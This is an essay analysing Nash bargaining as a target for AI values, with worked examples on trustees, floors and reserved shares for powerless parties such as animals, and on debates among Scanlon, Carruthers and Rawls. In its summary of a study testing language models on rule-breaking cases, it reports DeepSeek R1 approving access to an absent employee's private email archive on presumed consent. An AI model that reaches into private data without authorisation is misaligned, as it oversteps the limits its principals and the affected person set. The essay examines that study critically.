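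Equal weights don't prove that a bargain is impartial either. When our two parties divided the 100 units 60–40 or 70–30, both gained the same amount over their fallbacks, so their weights were equal. But an equal-weight sum is 100 for every possible division, so it gives no reason to choose one over another. The two bargains produced different divisions because the parties' fallbacks were different.

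### A trustee against a strong fallback

We need an example with a curved frontier to see a weighted sum pick out a single outcome. Let three parties have utilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, none of them negative, and suppose that the feasible outcomes are those that satisfy

$$a^2 + b^2 + c^2 \le 1.$$

Any one of A, B and C can get 1 if the other two get nothing, but if that party accepts slightly less, another can gain much more than the first gives up. If A accepts 0.9, for instance, B can get about 0.44. A's disagreement payoff is 0.5, while B's and C's are 0. C is powerless, and neither A nor B cares about it.

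Without a trustee for C, the rule is to maximise $(a - 0.5)\,b$. At the maximum, $b^2 = a(a - 0.5)$. Since $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, this means that $2a^2 - 0.5a - 1 = 0$, so A gets about 0.843, B gets about 0.538 and C gets nothing. The unprotected bargain is therefore also an "aggregation", equivalent to a weighted sum with weights of 2.91 for A, 1.86 for B and zero for C.

If C has a trustee, the rule is to maximise $(a - 0.5)\,b\,c$. B and C are now in the same position, so $b = c$, and the equation becomes $3a^2 - a - 1 = 0$. A gets about 0.768, and B and C get about 0.453 each. Compared with the bargain without a trustee, B gives up slightly more than A (0.085 versus 0.075), although B has the weaker fallback.

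The gains are now about 0.268 for A and 0.453 for C. Each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain, so A's weight is about 3.74 and C's is about 2.21, and A counts about 1.69 times as much as C. A, the strongest party, has the smallest gain and so the largest weight, because it already has 0.5 without a deal and even a good agreement adds only modestly to that.

Maximising an equal-weight sum would give each of the three a utility of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.577. The trustee moves the outcome towards this point but not all the way. The total utility is about 1.381 without the trustee, 1.674 with the trustee and 1.732 under the equal-weight sum. The table shows how the outcome with a trustee varies with A's fallback.

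| A's disagreement payoff | A gets | B and C each get | A's weight divided by C's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.527 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.768 | 0.453 | 1.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.879 | 0.337 | 2.61 |

A trustee gives C a place in the negotiation, but C still does worse when A becomes more powerful. The bargain and the equal-weight sum choose the same outcome only in the top row, where A has no advantage to fall back on.

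The top row also assumes that the three gains have equal exponents in the product. Designers using the weighted version of Nash's rule could give a more powerful party a larger exponent. If A's exponent is 2 and the others' are 1, A gets about 0.707 and B and C get 0.5 each, even though all three fallbacks are 0. A's weight in the equivalent sum is then about 1.41 times C's. To remove power from the bargain, designers therefore have to remove it from both the exponents and the disagreement point.

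Matveenko describes how power could enter through weights that look like moral judgments. In his model, a community arbitrates between the parties and tries to make the lowest weighted utility as high as possible, in the spirit of Rawls. But the parties have already influenced which weights the community considers acceptable, and their influence depends on things like media access, political connections and reputation. He proves that the result is the Nash solution with exponents that reflect the parties' bargaining power. The community could sincerely believe it was applying an egalitarian principle, but the outcome would still depend on who had shaped public opinion.

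### Why an impartial bargain may not be utilitarian

When all the disagreement payoffs are 0 in the curved example, the equal-weight sum, the Nash rule and a rule that makes the worst-off party as well off as possible all choose 0.577 for each party. They agree because the feasible set is symmetric across the three parties. In a less symmetrical example, they choose different outcomes.

Suppose A and B can divide one unit of resources, and both have disagreement payoffs of 0. The whole unit would give A a utility of 1 or B a utility of 3, and smaller shares would give proportionately less.

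| Rule | Share of resources for A | A's utility | B's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | None | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Nash rule | Half | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Best outcome for the worst off | Three-quarters | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

If A receives a share $r$, the unweighted sum is $r + 3(1 - r)$, which is largest when $r$ is 0. The Nash product is $3r(1 - r)$, which is largest when $r$ is one half. It would still be largest at one half if B could get 300 units of utility from the resources instead of 3. The implied weights are 2 for A and ⅔ for B, which cancel B's advantage in turning resources into utility.

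Here the Nash outcome lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian ones. *The Nash bargaining solution: sometimes more utilitarian, sometimes more egalitarian* proposes a way to measure which of the two it is closer to, and finds that this varies by problem.

A utilitarian could reply that the comparison depends on what the utility numbers represent. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato 2007) studies a rule that rescales each party's utility to run from zero to one before adding. Under that rule, the whole unit of resources is worth 1 to A and 1 to B, so every division has the same total and the rule no longer favours giving everything to B. The unweighted sum is a reason to favour B only if 3 units of B's utility matter three times as much as 1 unit of A's.

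Garrabrant uses characters from *Sesame Street* to show what can go wrong with such comparisons. If Cookie Monster gets enormous utility from every cookie, a utilitarian should give him nearly everything. If Oscar the Grouch hates everything and can only get a tiny amount of utility, an egalitarian who wants to raise the lowest utility should devote nearly everything to him.

The Nash rule avoids both problems because its result doesn't depend on the units, but for the same reason it doesn't account for real differences in how much each side benefits. Suppose B is an animal in severe pain, the resource is medicine, and each dose relieves three times as much suffering in B as in A. The Nash rule still splits the medicine equally between them. A utilitarian would regard that as a serious mistake, and anyone who wants to protect animals because of how much they suffer should be at least uneasy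 about it.

The Nash rule also differs from a fixed sum when someone faces several decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is equally divided between total utilitarianism and a common-sense moral view. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a budget on reducing the risk of human extinction or on helping local homeless people. Her utilitarian view slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Her common-sense view strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping homeless people. If she refuses to kill and spends the money on reducing extinction risk, the result is worth 9 on both views.

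If Jenny applies the Nash rule to both decisions together, with the lowest payoff on the Pareto frontier as each view's disagreement payoff, she chooses this compromise. If she applies it to each decision separately, she flips a fair coin for each. On Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's figures, the expected result of the coin flips is 0 on both views, so she passes up a compromise that is much better on both. Harsanyi's theorem concerns this kind of failure. Maximizing an unweighted sum of the same figures leads to the compromise whether she takes the decisions together or separately. Designers of a bargained target would therefore have good reason to let the parties bargain once over the system's whole policy rather than separately over each decision.

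### Where the formula becomes an impartial theory

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, use Nash's formula to evaluate states of society. They assume that there is an alternative called the origin, which is one of the worst states for every individual. They then set out criteria that a reasonable way of ranking social states should satisfy, and prove that their function satisfies them. The function multiplies everyone's gains, as in a Nash bargain, but measures the gains from the origin:

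$$(u_1 - o_1)\times(u_2 - o_2)\times\dots\times(u_n - o_n),$$

where $o_i$ is what individual $i$ gets in the worst state.

This small change to the formula greatly changes what it represents. A country with a strong army or its own AI system might have a high disagreement payoff, but neither would help it in a state that is as bad as possible for everyone. If the worst state in our curved example gives each party 0, then A's ability to get 0.5 on its own has no effect, and all three get 0.577. This theory is impartial because it counts everyone's interests regardless of their power. It isn't utilitarianism, though, since it would still divide the resources equally between A and B in the previous example.

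The common baseline doesn't make the outcome impartial without the trustee. If only A and B appear in the product and both have a baseline of 0, they get about 0.707 each and C still gets nothing. Power no longer affects the division between A and B, but it still determines who is included. Trustees alone don't make the outcome impartial either, since A then gets 0.768. On the outcome test, a bargain can collapse into impartial aggregation when its designers both include everyone on equal terms and measure gains from a baseline that power doesn't affect. The match with Nakamura and Kaneko's function is then exact, while the match with an equal-weight sum depends on the shape of the feasible set.

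Designers could reach this point without intending to. If a program models a negotiation between moral views, its designers have to invent the disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates. The anti-utopia point gives each party the lowest utility available to it, even if no single outcome is that bad for all of them. The random dictator point gives each party the utility it could expect if a lottery picked one of them to decide everything. In the curved example, if each party has the same chance of being picked, both baselines treat A, B and C alike, and with a trustee for C both lead to 0.577 for everyone. Designers may have moral reasons for choosing such a baseline, but they could also choose it because it is easy to calculate.

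With real parties, removing power from the baseline can leave a powerful party with no reason to sign. In the curved example, A gets 0.577 and would get 0.5 without a deal, so it still gains a little. If A could get 0.6 on its own, the impartial outcome would leave it worse off than no agreement. If the bargain used A's real fallback of 0.6 and gave C a trustee, A would get about 0.811 and have reason to accept, but B and C would get only about 0.414 each.

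## What trustees, shares and constraints each change

In the curved example, C's trustee obtained less as A's fallback improved. Floors and reserved shares work differently, which is easiest to see in the earlier example of dividing 100 units. A's fallback is again 30 and B's is 10. C is powerless, with a fallback of 0, and neither A nor B cares about it. Without protection for C, A gets 60 and B gets 40.

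Suppose a designer gives C a trustee, and C's gain counts equally with the others' in the product. Each of the three then gains 20 from the surplus of 60, so A gets 50, B gets 30 and C gets 20. If the designer instead sets a floor of 20 for C, A and B have 80 units to divide. That is 40 more than their combined fallbacks, so each gains 20 and they again get 50 and 30. Reserving 20% of the units for C has the same effect. The three methods give the same result only because 20 units is both a third of the surplus and a fifth of the total.

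### When the facts change

The table shows what A, B and C get, in that order, when one fact changes at a time.

| Situation | Equal trustee | Floor of 20 | 20% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 |
| A's fallback rises to 50 | 63.3, 23.3, 13.3 | 60, 20, 20 | 60, 20, 20 |
| A's fallback rises to 75 | 80, 15, 5 | No deal | No deal |
| Total doubles to 200 | 83.3, 63.3, 53.3 | 100, 80, 20 | 90, 70, 40 |
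| Total falls to 55 | 35, 15, 5 | No deal | 32, 12, 11 |

When A's fallback rises to 50, the surplus shrinks to 40 and the trustee secures only a third of that for C. The floor and the reserved share still give C 20. B then takes the whole loss from A's stronger position and drops to 20, whereas with a trustee B and C share the loss. On the power test, only the trustee leaves C exposed to other parties' power.

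That immunity has a limit. If A's fallback rises to 75, A and B need at least 85 units between them to do as well as they would alone, but a floor of 20 for C leaves them only 80. They reject the deal, and C gets nothing, whereas a trustee would have accepted 5 units for C. To avoid this, somebody would have to guarantee C's 20 units before the bargaining starts, whether or not A and B reach a deal.

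Growth has the opposite effect. If the total doubles, the floor still gives C 20 units, only a tenth of the total, and A and B have no reason to add anything. The reserved share grows to 40. The trustee gets C the most, 53.3, but only because the fallbacks haven't grown and A and B now have much more to lose if talks fail. If their fallbacks also doubled, the trustee would get C 40, the same as the reserved share.

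A welfare floor makes A and B bear the risk that helping C takes more resources than expected, whereas a trustee or a reserved share leaves that risk with C. Suppose it takes two units of resources to raise C's welfare by one. A welfare floor of 20 then requires 40 units, which leaves A and B with 40 and 20. With a trustee or a reserved share, C still receives 20 units of resources, but they produce only 10 units of welfare.

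The trustee's result also depends on what happens to C if talks fail, and A or B may be able to make that worse. Suppose that without an agreement A would run its own system and farm animals so intensively that C ended up at −30. The gains from agreement now total 90, so each party gains 30, leaving A with 60, B with 40 and C with 0. C's whole gain goes to bringing it back to zero, and A and B get what they would have got with no trustee. A floor of 20 would be unaffected.

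When C stands for future people, it may be unclear what its disagreement payoff is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Mary can have a child in winter, who will have serious ailments but a life worth living, or wait and have a different, healthier child in summer. A trustee for the winter child can't complain that Mary's choice made the child worse off, because the alternative was never to exist. An AI system's policy could affect who is born on a far larger scale, and a trustee for future people would have no fixed group to represent and no fallback from which to measure gains.

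A floor avoids this problem if it applies to whoever turns out to exist. But a future with nobody in it would satisfy such a floor. According to the encyclopedia, contractualists have a similar problem with extinction, because no future person would exist to object to it.

Designers could combine a trustee with a floor of 20. C would then get 20 when A's fallback is 50 and 53.3 when the total doubles. This looks attractive for C, but A and B would bear whichever protection took more from them.

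### Better off than what?

Under all three devices and the original facts, A and B each gain 20 over their fallbacks, 10 less than in the bargain they would have made without C.

The core is the set of feasible outcomes that no subgroup can improve on by itself. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) uses it to analyze whether a compromise would be stable. The paper is about cooperation between agents too far apart in the universe to affect each other, but the idea applies here too. Parties who could do better by making a separate deal plausibly would.

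The division 50, 30 and 20 is outside the core, because A and B can produce all 100 units without C and could take 60 and 40. Even if C got only one unit, A and B could split it between them and both be better off. So as long as A and B are free to make a deal without C, every outcome in the core gives C nothing.

Treutlein shows that the Nash solution can fall outside the core even in bargains with no protection. Suppose three parties have fallbacks of 0, two of them can produce 100 units by themselves, and the third raises the total to 110. The Nash rule gives each party 36.7 units, although the first two could have had 50 each by themselves. The third party isn't powerless, since it adds 10 units, but it receives far more than that. A critic who argues that protection destroys the mutual-advantage rationale because protected bargains lie outside the core should therefore reject some ordinary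 Nash bargains too.

In Treutlein's model, whether a stable agreement exists can depend on how players outside a breakaway group respond to it. C can't respond, so C can't deter A and B from breaking away.

Whether the rationale holds depends on which alternative the bargain is supposed to improve on. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contract as an agreement that leaves each person better off, in expectation, than their best outside option would. A's best outside option is 30 if it has to act alone and 60 if it can make a deal with B. The protected bargain is clearly better for A than the first but worse than the second.

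In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, T. M. Scanlon (2025) explains that for Gerald Gaus, a rule is justified only if everyone has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no rule in that area of life. Scanlon objects that a single person who doesn't care about certain others could then veto any requirement to help them. In our example, whether A would veto the protection for C depends on what we count as one rule. A will reject the protection if it is a separate rule, because A gets 60 without it and 50 with it. If A has to accept or reject the whole agreement, it will accept, because it gets only 30 otherwise. Designers can therefore make a protection pass Gaus's test by packaging it with everything A wants, and A may reasonably ask who decided on the package.

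The answer depends on enforcement. Suppose the only company able to build the system refuses to build any version that C's trustee hasn't approved. Without C, A now gets only 30 units and B only 10, rather than 100 between them, so the division 50, 30 and 20 is in the core. C is no longer powerless in the relevant sense, because its trustee can withhold the surplus. A floor or a reserved share works the same way if nobody will build a system that violates it. Mutual advantage then explains why A and B sign, but not why the company should have given C's trustee a veto.

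### How much C's trustee counts for

To calculate the trustee's 20 units, the designer had to assume that C's gain has the same exponent in the Nash product as A's and B's. If we leave their exponents at 1 and give C an exponent of $w$, C gets

$$\frac{60w}{2 + w}.$$

| C's bargaining weight | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54 | 34 | 12 |
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 45 | 25 | 30 |

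For A and B, these exponents can represent real bargaining power. C's estimated bargaining power is zero, and a weight of zero would give the trustee nothing, so the designer has to stipulate a positive weight. Giving each party a weight of 1 isn't a neutral default, because the animals' share depends on how many parties the designer counts them as. If animals have one trustee, they get 20 units. If farm animals, wild animals and future animals each have their own trustee with a weight of 1, they get 36 between them.

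To give C a third of all the units, as the impartial rule required, the designer has to set the weight at 2.5. That produces the same division as reserving a third of the units for C, so the overall division still wouldn't match the impartial rule's.

Someone also has to stipulate the size of a floor or a reserved share. A floor is easier to argue about than a bargaining weight, because people can check a claim like "20 units prevents severe suffering" against evidence about the animals. It's hard to imagine what evidence could show that a hen's bargaining weight is 1 and not 2.

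The devices also differ in what happens when the designer is too generous to C. A floor for C above 60 units rules out any bargain, because at least one of A and B would do better alone. A trustee can't cause this breakdown. Even with a weight of 100, C gets 58.8 units and A and B still gain 0.6 each, though they would hardly find so small a gain worth negotiating for.

### Scanlon's trustees and Carruthers's objection

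Philosophers were discussing trustees for animals decades before the current work on AI. Scanlon considered the idea in a 1982 essay, available in Portuguese as *Contratualismo e utilitarismo* (2025). He holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles nobody could reasonably reject. He thinks morality applies to a being if it makes sense to talk of justifying our conduct to a being of that kind, and he gives three necessary conditions.

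- Things must be able to go better or worse for the being. A trustee then has some basis for accepting terms on its behalf.
- Its good must be similar enough to ours for comparison. Whether it's reasonable to reject a principle depends on how the losses to one party compare with the losses to others under the alternatives.
- It must have a point of view, so that there is something it is like to be that being.

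Someone could act as trustee for a forest or an ant colony, but Scanlon thinks morality doesn't cover them. A creature that can feel pain appears to meet all three conditions, though he leaves open whether meeting them is enough.

Scanlon's support for trustees is weaker than this may suggest. *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality* (Elmore, 2021) explains that in his 1998 book, Scanlon allows that his theory could be extended to animals through trustees but doesn't adopt the extension. He prefers to say that pain is bad and that causing it without justification is wrong in a broader sense, even though it doesn't wrong the animal itself. He does apply the trustee idea to people with severe cognitive disabilities, because they are born to humans. Elmore agrees with another critic, Matthew Talbert, that this looks like favouritism towards our own species.

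In *The Animals Issue*, Peter Carruthers rejects trustees for animals altogether. He assumes that animals can suffer and that moral truths are whatever rational agents would hypothetically agree to, so the agents can't bring moral beliefs to the negotiation. He asks why they would appoint anyone to represent animals unless they already believed that animals deserve protection. That belief would assume the moral standing that the contract was meant to explain. He thinks the point is even clearer against Scanlon's version of the contract, where real people know who they are and have no reason to appoint a trustee.

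*Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of Carruthers's 1992 book, adds two objections. First, trustees would obtain too much for animals. The negotiators have no moral beliefs, so the trustees can't accept less than equal rights on the grounds that animals matter less. Second, there would be no principled place to stop, and people could demand trustees for plants, mountains and ancient buildings. In his lecture notes, *Contractualism on animals*, Carruthers considers the reply that such things have no interests. He answers that trees, at least, have a good of their own, and asks why that isn't enough.

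Carruthers's prediction of equal rights fails for a bargained target. It relies on Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which nobody has a better fallback than anyone else. In our example everybody knows their fallback, and an equal trustee gets 20 units for C while A gets 50. When A grows stronger, C's share falls to 13.3. Refusing would leave C with nothing, so the trustee doesn't need a moral reason to settle for less.

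Scanlon can answer the demand for a stopping point, because a mountain has no point of view and, as far as we know, neither does a tree. The stopping point also affects C. If the designer gives a mountain a trustee with a weight of 1, four claimants share the surplus and C drops from 20 units to 15. With floors, protecting the mountain would take something from A and B but needn't take anything from C. So a designer who uses trustees has more reason to be strict about what gets one.

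The charge of circularity is harder to answer. It succeeds against anyone who claims that self-interested agreement explains all of morality, including who has moral standing. Scanlon doesn't claim this. In his 1982 essay he says the desire for reasonable agreement, not the pursuit of mutual advantage, is fundamental, and in 2025 he partly regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. For him, morality rests on the reasons individuals have to accept or reject principles. He has a separate account of why C counts, so he can give C a trustee without circularity.

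A designer who defends a bargain by mutual advantage can't borrow Scanlon's trustee, because Scanlon excludes agreements that people accept only because they are in a weak bargaining position. When A's fallback rises to 50, a Nash trustee has to give up a third of what C had, while Scanlon's trustee could reasonably object that A's stronger position is irrelevant. If Scanlon's reasons are needed to explain why C has a trustee, Carruthers is right that those reasons don't come from the bargain.

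This supports step 4 of the collapse objection, that protections rest on a moral premise, but not step 5. Carruthers shows that including C in the bargain requires a prior moral belief, but not that this belief determines how many units anyone gets. In our example, it doesn't.

Norcross replies to Carruthers that all the well-known versions of social contract theory beg the question against animals' moral standing. If that's right, leaving C out of the contract needs a defense too, and Carruthers can't treat it as the default. The reply has less force against a bargained target, because the mutual-advantage rationale gives a non-moral reason for leaving C out.

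According to the encyclopedia, utilitarians have a different complaint about trustees. They think the suffering itself is enough to explain why hurting an animal is wrong, so asking whether we could justify it to a trustee is too indirect. For a designer, this is an argument for floors, because if the trustee's only function is to prevent suffering, the designer could set a limit on suffering and skip the negotiation. A trustee is more useful when C's needs aren't obvious in advance. For example, Elmore argues that a dog's trustee would object to neglect as well as pain, because the dog has come to expect things from its owner.

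Elmore also reports Talbert's point that Scanlon's theory depends on what people could reasonably reject if they thought carefully, whether or not they actually do. In effect, everyone is their own trustee. Similarly, if an AI system models a negotiation between A, B and C, none of them takes part in person, and all three depend on the system's idea of what they would say. But A and B, unlike C, can read the result and protest.

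### Treating absent people as present

Levine and colleagues propose Resource-Rational Contractualism, under which AI systems should act on the agreements people would reach under ideal conditions, and should approximate those agreements when working them out would take too many resources. One way they formalise the ideal is with the Nash product. The system then chooses the method whose expected Nash product is highest after subtracting a penalty for the computation, time or consultation it uses. It could ask people directly, simulate a negotiation, or apply a rule that earlier negotiations would have supported. It could also use preset weights for each person's welfare, with equal weights as a reasonable default. Designers would then choose openly the kind of weights that a Nash bargain only implies.

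The formula already contains trustees, though Levine and colleagues don't call them that. It includes the gains of everyone the decision affects, even people whose agreement the others don't need.

Levine and colleagues tested four language models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) on cases in which breaking a common rule might benefit people. They developed their prompts on 130 stories in which a rich stranger offers a man named Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property while the neighbour is away and cannot be reached. In one hard case, Hank would get $1 million for replacing one flower with a plastic one, while in an easy case he would get ten cents for pouring concrete down the drains. The main test used 240 stories about AI agents, half of them easy and half hard.

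The researchers labelled the correct answers themselves, based on what would bring mutual benefit. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and to follow it in every easy one.

Each model answered under four kinds of prompt. The first asked only for a yes or no. The second told the model to find the obvious rules and apply them. The third told it to list the stakeholders and possible actions, simulate a negotiation, and recommend what the bargainers would agree to. The fourth told it to choose between rules and simulated bargaining based on how unusual the situation was and how much was at stake.

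Under the bargaining prompt, the model must assume that all stakeholders are present and taking part, even if the story places them elsewhere. It must also treat whatever they agree on as the moral answer and ignore any prior ideas about rights and virtue.

Simulated bargaining was almost perfectly accurate on easy and hard cases but used the most tokens, the units of text that a model generates. Rule-following used few tokens and did well on easy cases but badly on hard ones. When the models could choose, they tended to use rules for easy cases and bargaining more often for hard ones, and their accuracy and token use fell between those of the two methods. The simple yes-or-no prompt used few tokens and was reasonably accurate, though less so on hard cases. The prompt that let models choose helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model tested.

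In one hard case, an AI assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of Chloe, an employee who is travelling and unreachable. Without it, the team could lose a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security. DeepSeek R1's answer was no under both the yes-or-no prompt and the rule-following prompt. Its answer was yes when it simulated a negotiation, on the reasoning that Chloe would probably consent because she shared in the benefits and the intrusion was small.

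The high accuracy of simulated bargaining is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt told the models to maximise mutual benefit and the researchers had defined the correct answers by mutual benefit. The scores mainly show that the models could follow the instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash also helped write the AI-agent stories it was then tested on. Levine and colleagues themselves call for more varied and representative cases.

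For powerless parties, the bigger limitation is that Chloe is only away for a few days. She could consent if someone reached her, she can complain when she gets back, and she gains from the decision. C can neither consent nor complain, and A and B each lose 10 units so that C can have 20. A closer test would give the models a farm to manage, where cheaper cages benefit the farmer and the customers, and see what they recommend for the hens. The answer might depend on whether the model listed the hens as stakeholders, and the prompt leaves that to the model.

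## Whether the unprotected bargain was free of moral assumptions

Step 1 of the collapse objection says that a bargained target spares people from accepting a contested moral theory. One reply is that designers may already make moral judgements when they set up an ordinary bargain. For example, somebody has to decide whether the hens are stakeholders even if nobody proposes a trustee, a floor or a reserved share for them. If designers do make such judgements, the bargain was never morally neutral, so protecting animals can't destroy its neutrality.

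### The symmetry axiom

Nash derived his formula in 1950 from four axioms:

- Efficiency: the parties don't pass up an outcome that would be better for all of them.
- Scale invariance: changing the units of a party's utility doesn't change the outcome.
- Independence: if the parties lose some options they weren't going to choose anyway, they still choose the same outcome.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.

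In the division of 100 units with fallbacks of 30 and 10, the parties can reach any pair of gains that adds up to 60 or less. Swapping the parties leaves this set of options unchanged, so by symmetry they gain equally, and by efficiency they gain 30 each.

The general proof for two parties reduces other cases to this one. It starts with the outcome that has the largest product of gains, and rescales each party's utility so that its gain there is 1. Every feasible pair of gains then adds up to 2 or less. If every pair adding up to 2 or less were feasible, the set would be symmetric, so each party would gain 1. By independence, each still gains 1 when the pairs that aren't actually feasible are removed.

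Without symmetry, the other three axioms allow any split of the surplus. For example, if the first party's gain has an exponent of 2 and the second's has an exponent of 1, the first party gets 40 of the 60 units of surplus, or 70 units in total.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, symmetry means that bargainers reason alike, so neither is willing to give or take more than the other would in the same situation. This seems reasonable, but someone can deny it without being irrational. The economist Thomas Schelling criticized the assumption in 1959, and the philosopher John Thrasher has more recently argued that it is a substantive constraint that rationality doesn't imply.

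In a simple game, each party writes down how much of the 60 units it wants. If the demands add up to 60 or less, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. If the first party expects the second to write 20, its best demand is 40. If the second expects the first to write 40, its best demand is 20. So 40 and 20 is as rational a pair of demands as 30 and 30, and so is every other pair that adds up to 60. Thrasher thinks that theorists who use symmetry to get a unique answer undermine their own project of showing that justice results from a rational bargain.

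This doesn't yet show that symmetry is a moral assumption, since an assumption can go beyond rationality without being moral. The encyclopedia mentions Ariel Rubinstein's proof that parties who take turns making offers will, in certain cases, reach the same division as Nash's formula. In Rubinstein's model, the split depends on how patient each party is. When offers come in quick succession, equally patient parties divide the surplus almost equally, while a party that discounts the future at half the other's rate gets about two-thirds.

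For real parties, we can treat symmetry as a factual claim that may be false. It becomes a moral assumption when designers impose it on parties they know to be unequal, for instance by giving a patient superpower and a desperate small state the same exponent because that seems fair. Nash's work doesn't settle which use he had in mind. According to the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, he wasn't clear whether his solution was meant to predict what bargainers do or recommend what they should do.

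### Better off than the status quo, a fight or an equal split

Contract theorists disagree about the baseline from which to measure gains. The encyclopedia's examples include a state of nature and the rules people currently live under. A designer could also start from an equal division. Suppose current arrangements give our two parties 30 and 10 units, while a fight would leave them with 45 and 5.

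| Baseline | Fallbacks | Nash outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Current arrangements | 30, 10 | 60, 40 |
| What each could seize | 45, 5 | 70, 30 |
| Equal division | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

When equal division is the baseline, the parties have nothing left to bargain over, because both want the same units. If they wanted different things, they could still trade. In each row, every party does at least as well as its baseline, so a designer could say that nobody loses in any of the three outcomes, but would still have to explain why that baseline is the relevant one.

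In a lecture published in 1955, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite described two musicians, Matthew and Luke, who are within earshot of each other and have to divide up the evenings for playing. Matthew, who plays the trumpet, prefers both of them playing at once to silence, while Luke, who plays the piano, prefers silence. If they can't agree, the noise is worse for Luke than for Matthew. Braithwaite concluded that a fair division gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17.

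Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objects that Matthew gets more evenings purely because of his threat advantage. He then changes the example so that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would be fair for Matthew to play whenever and as often as he likes. Rawls thinks something has clearly gone wrong.

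Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, generalizes the complaint by arguing that distribution according to threat advantage isn't a conception of justice at all. Trial by combat also settles disputes, but principles of justice are meant to avoid relying on force and cunning. They must rank people's claims by relevant features that don't depend on social position or the ability to intimidate. Rawls thinks Braithwaite's analysis lacks a morally acceptable status quo, and he cites Amartya Sen's argument that Nash's solution has a similar defect. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later book in which Rawls adds that the conditions for a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that inevitably arise in any society over time.

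Rawls's argument shows that a bargain's result is fair only if its baseline is, but not that every bargain has a moral baseline. It works against Braithwaite because he wanted fairness. Lucas, in *Moralists and Gamesmen*, describes Braithwaite's project as a reconstruction of the concept "sensible-prudent-and-fair". But Rawls said in 1958 that he wasn't criticizing game theory as an analysis of how rational, amoral egoists might behave. His criticism therefore doesn't apply to a designer who leaves Matthew with his 26 evenings and claims only that Matthew and Luke will both accept the deal.

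Designers who want a fair result can build fairness into the baseline. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* proposes that parties choose their disagreement points as rights, under a moral rule that combines Kantian ethics with utilitarian altruism. This is meant to equalize their bargaining power before they divide the surplus. Gauthier also limits what may count as a party's starting position. A bargain with a baseline chosen for such reasons contains moral assumptions even if it gives animals nothing.

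### What the utility numbers leave out

Nash's theory uses only the utilities the parties could reach together and the utilities they would have without a deal. The economist John Roemer complained that bargaining theory therefore discards information needed for justice. Suppose the second party has a fallback of 10, either because the first party burned the second party's crops or because the second party gambled away its savings. The Nash rule gives the parties 60 and 40 in both cases, because the utilities are the same. Most people would think the fire matters to what the first party owes the second, but the theory doesn't take it into account.

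Some of the information that utilities do contain is also contentious. Because they come from how a party ranks gambles, its attitude to risk affects its share. Suppose two parties with fallbacks of 0 divide 100 units. The first party's utility equals the number of units it gets, and the second's is the square root of that number. The second party is cautious: it would be just as happy with 25 units for certain as with an even chance of 100 or nothing. If the first party gets $x$ units, the Nash product is

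$$x\sqrt{100 - x},$$

which is largest when $x$ is 66⅔. The cautious party gets only a third of the units. If the designer measured both parties' gains in units instead, they would get 50 each.

In a real negotiation, a cautious party may well settle for less, and predicting this requires no moral judgement. But a designer who models the negotiation has to decide whether caution should reduce a party's share. This matters most for the poor, who often have good reason to be cautious because they could not absorb a loss.

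The scale invariance axiom removes still more information. The behavioural economics slides describe an axiom, apparently this one, as not really implied by rationality, and as destroying the language needed to compare one person's gains with another's. *Fair Bargains* treats the bargaining problem as a decision for a fair arbitrator, and considers one who accepts such comparisons. This arbitrator would want to use the Suppes–Sen principle, under which one outcome is better than another if it would be better for somebody and worse for nobody once we allow people to swap places. Suppose the choice is between gains of 10 and 40 for the two parties and gains of 40 and 20. Neither option is better for both parties. But swapping the parties in the second option gives gains of 20 and 40, which the arbitrator can judge better than 10 and 40 only if both parties' gains are measured on a common scale.

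A defender of Nash's axiom can reply that it lets designers avoid taking sides when people disagree about whose gains matter more. This is a good reason to adopt the axiom, but it's about how to treat people who disagree. Rationality doesn't require the axiom, and someone who thinks the worst-off should come first can reasonably reject it.

### Why existing humans?

Designers who want to include everyone's views have to say who everyone is. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI system would follow the wishes we would have if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished to be, and had grown up farther together. The system would act on those wishes where they converge. Like a bargain, this proposal needs a list of participants, and the standard version includes only humans who exist now.

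Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* describes the case for this list. On the view Moret associates with Yudkowsky, animals need not be included directly, because if their interests ought to count, humans would come to want this on reflection and the system would act accordingly. Moret attributes two further arguments to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The first is that human preferences already include concern for animals, and an AI system would act on that concern less short-sightedly than humans do. The second is that it's hard to see why humans should build a system that cares more about animals than they do.

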